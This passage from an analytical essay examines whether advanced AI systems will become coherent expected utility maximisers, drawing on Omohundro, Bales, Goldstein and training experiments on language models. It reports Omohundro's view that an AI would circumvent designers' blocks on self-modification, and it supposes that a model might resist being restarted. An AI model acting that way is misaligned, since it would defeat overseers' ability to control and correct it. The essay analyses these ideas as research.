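The essay also has an example of violating the independence axiom, adapted from a well-known experiment. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that the person has only a 50% chance of getting to play, so holding both preferences violates independence.

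Suppose a switch is set to the $1 million, and a coin toss will decide whether the person plays. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble, because she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If she wins the toss, she prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back. If she loses the toss, she has wasted the first penny. Either way, she would have been better off leaving the switch alone. She could avoid the loss by looking ahead and not paying the first penny, so this example is no more decisive than the dean's simple money pump.

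### Incoherence that costs nothing

Bales restates the argument for artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI systems roughly as cognitively capable as humans or more so. His version has three premises:

- Exploitability: an agent that violates any axiom of expected utility theory will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
- Avoidance: advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses.
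- Informativeness: knowing that these systems act as if they maximised expected utility helps people predict what they will do.

He rejects all three, but he thinks that a weaker claim survives in each case.

Exploitability fails as a measure of irrationality here because nobody has found a money pump against violations of continuity. Suppose an AI system designed to promote wellbeing regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of that outcome, and the same price to remove a 0.001% risk or any smaller one. The system gets something it values for every penny, so it has no guaranteed loss, even though its choices may look foolish.

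If an AI system's preferences violate continuity, an adversary might try to exploit the system by promising to prevent infinite suffering in return for £100. Bales replies that the system would consider whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere, since the adversary may be lying. Violating continuity therefore needn't make the system easy to exploit.

Incomplete preferences are a second gap, because an agent such as Nora can follow a rule that prevents losses without completing her preferences. Bales still suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds for his purpose, which is to model how an AI system behaves. Thornley asks whether the system will actually decide by maximising expected utility. If Nora's choices under a plan look like those of someone with complete preferences, an observer can model them that way even though her preferences are still incomplete.

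Bales considers three ways to continue without a money pump for continuity. The first is to argue that advanced AI will also avoid paying a fixed price to remove ever smaller risks, but he sees no good reason to expect that. The second is to drop continuity and use a formal model with fewer axioms, which would rule out less behaviour. The third is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. This is reasonable for a modeller, but it gives up part of Omohundro's conclusion, because the modeller assumes continuity without showing that any pressure on the agent produces it.

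### Whether the agent would notice

Even where incoherence leads to losses, an agent has to find it before it can repair it. Checking whether a list of credences is coherent is NP-complete. Bales reports a similar problem for decisions, where maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. The agent can make the problem easier by using coarser descriptions, but then it ignores distinctions that might matter.

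Greater intelligence could even make an agent less consistent, because a more capable agent can draw finer distinctions and form preferences about them, which leaves it with more preferences to reconcile. Bales cites observations that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms while humans violate them in various ways. He offers this only as a suggestive argument, and it is weak because an animal with few options has few chances to be inconsistent.

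In his essay, Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. He adds that if an inconsistency is too hard for a powerful AI system to detect, humans won't detect it either, so the system will still look coherent to them. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict how such a system will appear to humans, but it doesn't show that the system is safe from loss, because its adversaries may include other AI systems. Bales mentions that an adversary with access to an AI system's source code might find ways to exploit it that humans never use on one another.

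### Whether it would change itself

Omohundro expects an advanced system to overcome any barrier to improving itself. If its designers block access to its code, it will look for a way around this. If they make it averse to editing its own code, it may build other agents to make the improvements, or add a new layer of software and edit that. In his view, a change that makes a system more efficient benefits it for the rest of its existence, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to make the change.

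He also expects it to be very careful about its goals. A system that loves books would strongly oppose a change that made it want to burn them. He allows a few exceptions, such as a system that might add a desire for revenge to its goals and reveal it to others to deter attacks.

These two tendencies conflict when an agent considers repairing a preference. The argument for protecting a utility function assumes that the agent has one, and an agent with circular preferences does not. Whichever preference it drops, it will later act against something it wants now. Bales identified the same drawback for an AI system training its successor, though he notes that it arises only if the system cares about outcomes regardless of which agent brings them about. The agent may still repair the preference, but doing so is less clearly an improvement than making an algorithm faster.

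The legal scholar Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, goes further and argues that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts assume. Bales is also unsure whether to expect self-modification, so he bases his case that AI systems will avoid exploitability on a wider set of pressures. People work to make AI systems more capable, keep the capable ones and abandon the others, and use AI to improve AI. If exploitability makes a system less capable, these pressures should reduce exploitability whether or not the system wants to change.

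This is a stronger argument than Omohundro's, because it doesn't depend on the agent's motives. But competition leaves some exploitable agents in place. Companies face intense commercial pressure, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Democracies compete with other states, even though each new government can reverse earlier choices. Presumably the losses are small or the advantages of voting outweigh them.

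Bales concludes that complete immunity would probably not be worth it for an AI system, for the reasons behind the cost condition in the previous section. But pressure to avoid losses will probably still bring AI systems closer to maximising expected utility than they would otherwise be, especially in situations that are common or where exploitation is a serious risk.

### Three kinds of repair

An agent can remove its losses without becoming an expected utility maximiser. The academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A has at least three options.

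| Repair | What she does | What remains incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| A new rule of choice | Keeps her preferences, but resolves to refuse the dean's offers and does so | All of her circular preferences |
| A local fix | Drops one preference when it is about to take her round in a circle | Any preferences that have not yet caused trouble |
| Full coherence | Ranks every contract and every gamble over contracts consistently | Nothing |

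Omohundro's conclusion follows only if the agent makes her preferences fully coherent. She could instead adopt a new rule of choice, which is easy and can protect many preferences at once, but she would have to follow it even when it goes against what she currently wants. If her preferences are incomplete, a suitable rule doesn't require her to act against them.

In a local fix, the academic might accept the dean's offers until one would return her to a contract she has already held. She refuses that offer, and from then on she prefers the contract she has. Which contract she keeps depends on which one she started with.

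| First contract | Exchanges she pays for | Offer she refuses | Her ranking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A for C, then C for B | B for A | B, C, A |
| B | B for A, then A for C | C for B | C, A, B |
| C | C for B, then B for A | A for C | A, B, C |

In each case, she has paid $40 and holds the contract that she now ranks first. She has given up one of her three preferences and kept the other two, so the dean can't lead her through the same cycle of trades again. But three academics with identical preferences would end up with three different rankings. An adversary who controlled the order of the offers could choose which ranking an agent adopted. For an AI system with important responsibilities, this influence over its preferences might matter much more than the loss of $40.

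### Why avoiding loss does not choose the preferences

As the three rankings illustrate, the argument from loss does not favour any one consistent ranking over the others. Yudkowsky points out that at least six consistent rankings of three pizza toppings would stop someone from paying for a series of swaps that ends with the topping they started with.

The same is true of the choice between $1 million and $5 million. The inconsistent person could always choose the gamble on $5 million, or always choose the better chance of $1 million. Let *u* be the value to her of the first $1 million, and *d* the value of the other $4 million. She should choose the gamble if 0.9(*u* + *d*) is greater than *u*, that is, if *d* is more than a ninth of *u*. Whether *d* is that large depends on what she would do with the money.

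Preferences about lives can also be consistent in more than one way. If Robert, the hospital administrator, wants to save as many lives as possible, he should spend as if each life had a consistent price. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, with none in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 or $590,000 equally well. He could also value a child's life at five times an old person's, as long as he did so consistently. Similarly, Joshua could make his credences coherent by adopting the known chances or by moving to 0.5 and 0.5.

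So even if Omohundro's argument is entirely correct, we still wouldn't know what a coherent AI system wants. It might have kept most of its original preferences, or dropped the ones its developers cared about.

### How little coherence predicts

Bales has a more basic objection to the idea that coherence makes behaviour predictable. Suppose an agent pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look circular, but they are not if it values a banana at the first exchange more than an apple, a carrot at the second more than a banana, and an apple at the third more than a carrot. In that case, the agent has maximised its utility.

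One can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility by giving high utility to whatever the agent does and none to anything else. Saying that an AI system will maximise expected utility therefore rules out nothing until one limits the utility functions it might have. Omohundro's first step has the same problem. If the agent really wanted those three exchanges, it lost nothing by paying for them. Calling the threepence a loss assumes that the agent cares about money and about which fruit it has, but not about when it has each fruit.

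Bales suggests two ways to find reasonable limits. If future AI systems descend from present ones, research on present training methods may show what kinds of goals those methods produce. There may also be general reasons to expect simple utility functions, such as their being easier to compute. A system that gains 1 unit of utility for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, would have a reason to survive and acquire resources. That prediction is important, but it follows mostly from how broad the goal is.

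He therefore recommends using several models of advanced AI together, which could include expected utility theory, game theory, theories of the mind from cognitive science, and less formal accounts of what it means to pursue a goal. Learning which goals a system has may be more useful than establishing that it pursues them with perfect consistency.

### Training on text that disagrees with itself

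Current language models provide a test of whether capable systems lose their inconsistencies. Omohundro remarked that a system's irrationality often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. Training on human text can produce such a conflict, because many writers are each consistent but disagree with one another.

Dragonevskiy proves a general version of the earlier example of formal and informal questions. Two authors write equal amounts of text, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. A proportion (1 + ρ)/2 of the first author's text is formal, compared with (1 − ρ)/2 of the second's. By Bayes' rule, a model that predicts the text perfectly will have credence (1 + ρ)/2 in the claim after a formal question and (1 − ρ)/2 after an informal one. The adversary's guaranteed profit is the difference, ρ, which was 0.2 in the earlier example.

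More text or a larger model won't remove this profit, because the model's predictions are already perfect. Its credences are coherent within either style, because a mixture of coherent credences is coherent. But training to predict text never compares the model's answers to the same question in two styles. Dragonevskiy concludes that the training objective needs an extra term that compares them.

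The theorem is a good argument against expecting better prediction alone to produce coherence. It doesn't show that language models must remain exploitable, because developers can add the missing term and already train models in other ways after the initial training on text.

### Goldstein's argument that language models stay exploitable

The philosopher Goldstein is more pessimistic. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, he argues that the way language models produce answers guarantees incoherence. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then either gives the most probable answer or picks one at random according to the probabilities. He assumes that an ideal model's probabilities respect the meanings of sentences, and that the model is uncertain which answer is right.

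Suppose A and B exclude each other, and the model is divided between three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| | Probability the model gives the hypothesis | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second hypothesis | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third hypothesis | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

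Each hypothesis is coherent. When someone asks about A or about B, the first hypothesis gives the most probable answer. But the other two hypotheses give the same answer about "A or B", and their combined probability is higher than the first's. If each bet pays $100, the model will buy a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel and the model loses $40.

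Preferences can fail in the same way. Suppose the model gives probability 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C, and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. Then "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" each have probability 0.6. If the model always gives the most probable answer, its choices will form a cycle, as the firm's board's did when it voted by majority. Choosing answers at random makes matters worse, since the model can then give contradictory answers to the same question.

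The last row of the table suggests a repair. Goldstein notes that a person uncertain between the three hypotheses would average them, and the averages are coherent because 21% and 25% add up to 46%. He adds that a language model doesn't combine its probabilities this way when it produces an answer. But someone who uses the model for forecasts could calculate the average from its probabilities for each answer, so a new rule for reading off the forecasts would be enough to make them coherent.

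The model could also do the calculation before it answers. If it has worked out that the average is 21%, it can assign almost all its probability to "21%" coming next, and the incoherence disappears. Goldstein considers models that are certain of their answers, but he thinks training works against them, because it rewards accurate predictions of varied text and penalises extreme predictions. That is plausible for a model that answers at once, but much less so for one that reasons first, since its reasoning may leave only one sensible continuation. His argument therefore identifies a way for models to be incoherent, but "never" is too strong.

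He accepts that a model can be coherent within one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. He compares this to resolute choice, because the model sticks to those answers even if it would have answered differently without them. Sticking to earlier answers is a new rule of choice, and it has no effect after the conversation ends.

### Repairs that developers make

Developers can make more lasting changes. Andrews proposes giving a model artificial choice problems during training and penalising it for inconsistent answers. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the model's answers are with each other. The penalty is the guaranteed loss per unit staked for credences, and one minus Afriat's index for purchases.

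Those two penalties are not enough to produce an expected utility maximiser, whose beliefs and preferences must also be consistent with each other. Suppose a model buys tickets that pay 3 if it rains and tickets that pay 3 if it stays dry.

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Budget | Model buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 rain ticket and 2 dry tickets |
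| Second purchase | 2 | 1 | 50 | 20 rain tickets and 10 dry tickets |

These purchases satisfy the revealed preference axiom, because the model couldn't have afforded the second bundle on the first occasion. But if extra money is never worth more to the model as it gets richer, it should buy more of the expensive ticket than the cheap one only if it assigns the expensive ticket at least twice the probability of paying out. Its first purchase therefore makes sense only if it considers dry weather at least twice as likely as rain, and its second only if it considers rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. If its beliefs did not change between the purchases, no single probability of rain explains both.

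Andrews adds a third penalty for such faults, using a theorem by Echenique and Saito. If the penalty is zero, one set of probabilities and one utility function of this kind can explain every choice the model made in the test. This standard may be too strict, because it also penalises a model for preferring known risks to unknown ones, which a developer might consider sensible caution. Andrews mentions weaker sets of axioms that allow this preference, so the developer has to decide which form of coherence to train for.

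There is good evidence that training and reasoning reduce violations. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the expected utility axioms in language models, but substantially fewer in models that used extra reasoning. Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for accurate forecasts, and it also did better on the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues, although they had not trained it for consistency. Kim and colleagues reduced another kind of inconsistency, in how a model's beliefs change over repeated sampling, by training directly against it.

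Andrews also cites less encouraging results. Wen found that telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist, substantially increased its violations of the revealed preference axiom. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models largely satisfy the expected utility axioms, but Ajayi and colleagues later found considerable incoherence when they varied the questions.

In Dragonevskiy's experiments, repairing one kind of inconsistency also reduced another. He penalised Qwen2.5-1.5B only for inconsistent prices on pairs of claims, such as a claim and its negation, but the model also became more consistent on sets of three claims, such as comparisons of the heights of three mountains. Its average inconsistency score on these sets fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, whereas training on facts alone raised it to 0.020.

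With a model from another family, Phi-3.5-mini, the penalty roughly halved the profit from asking questions in two formats, from 0.125 to 0.061. When tested on a way of expressing negation that it had not met in training, this model scored 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a model trained without the penalty. But its score on the familiar wording was almost exactly zero, so some of the repair was specific to the words used. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, one of four runs ended with only 51% of facts correct, about what guessing would achieve. Four further runs with different weights on the penalties avoided this.

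In these training experiments, people chose which inconsistencies to measure and changed the model to remove them. The model didn't have to detect a loss or try to avoid one. The experiments support Bales's claim that outside pressure can make AI systems more coherent, but they provide little evidence about whether a system would repair itself. Extra reasoning is closer to what Omohundro had in mind, since the model may find a conflict in its own answers and resolve it. But this doesn't change the model, so the next conversation can start with the same conflict. To make a lasting repair, an agent would need either some way to influence its own training or a memory that carries over between conversations, and a reason to use it to remove the conflict.

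Developers' reasons for repairing an agent's preferences also differ from the agent's own. Developers may bear the losses of every copy, and they care which preferences the model ends up with. Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals, so his penalties can only supplement other training. Mazeika and colleagues found some unappealing goals in the larger models that came closest to satisfying the axioms.

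A developer might even have a reason to leave some inconsistencies in place. Goldstein suggests that humans could use money pumps to take resources away from AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. He adds that short conversations may be safer, because a model has less opportunity to settle on stable preferences. However, a model that had formed preferences during a long conversation might resist being restarted, since the next conversation could produce an agent with different preferences. Money pumps would also be an unreliable safeguard, because criminals could use them as easily as the developer could, and a system that kept a record of its trades across conversations could learn to refuse such trades.
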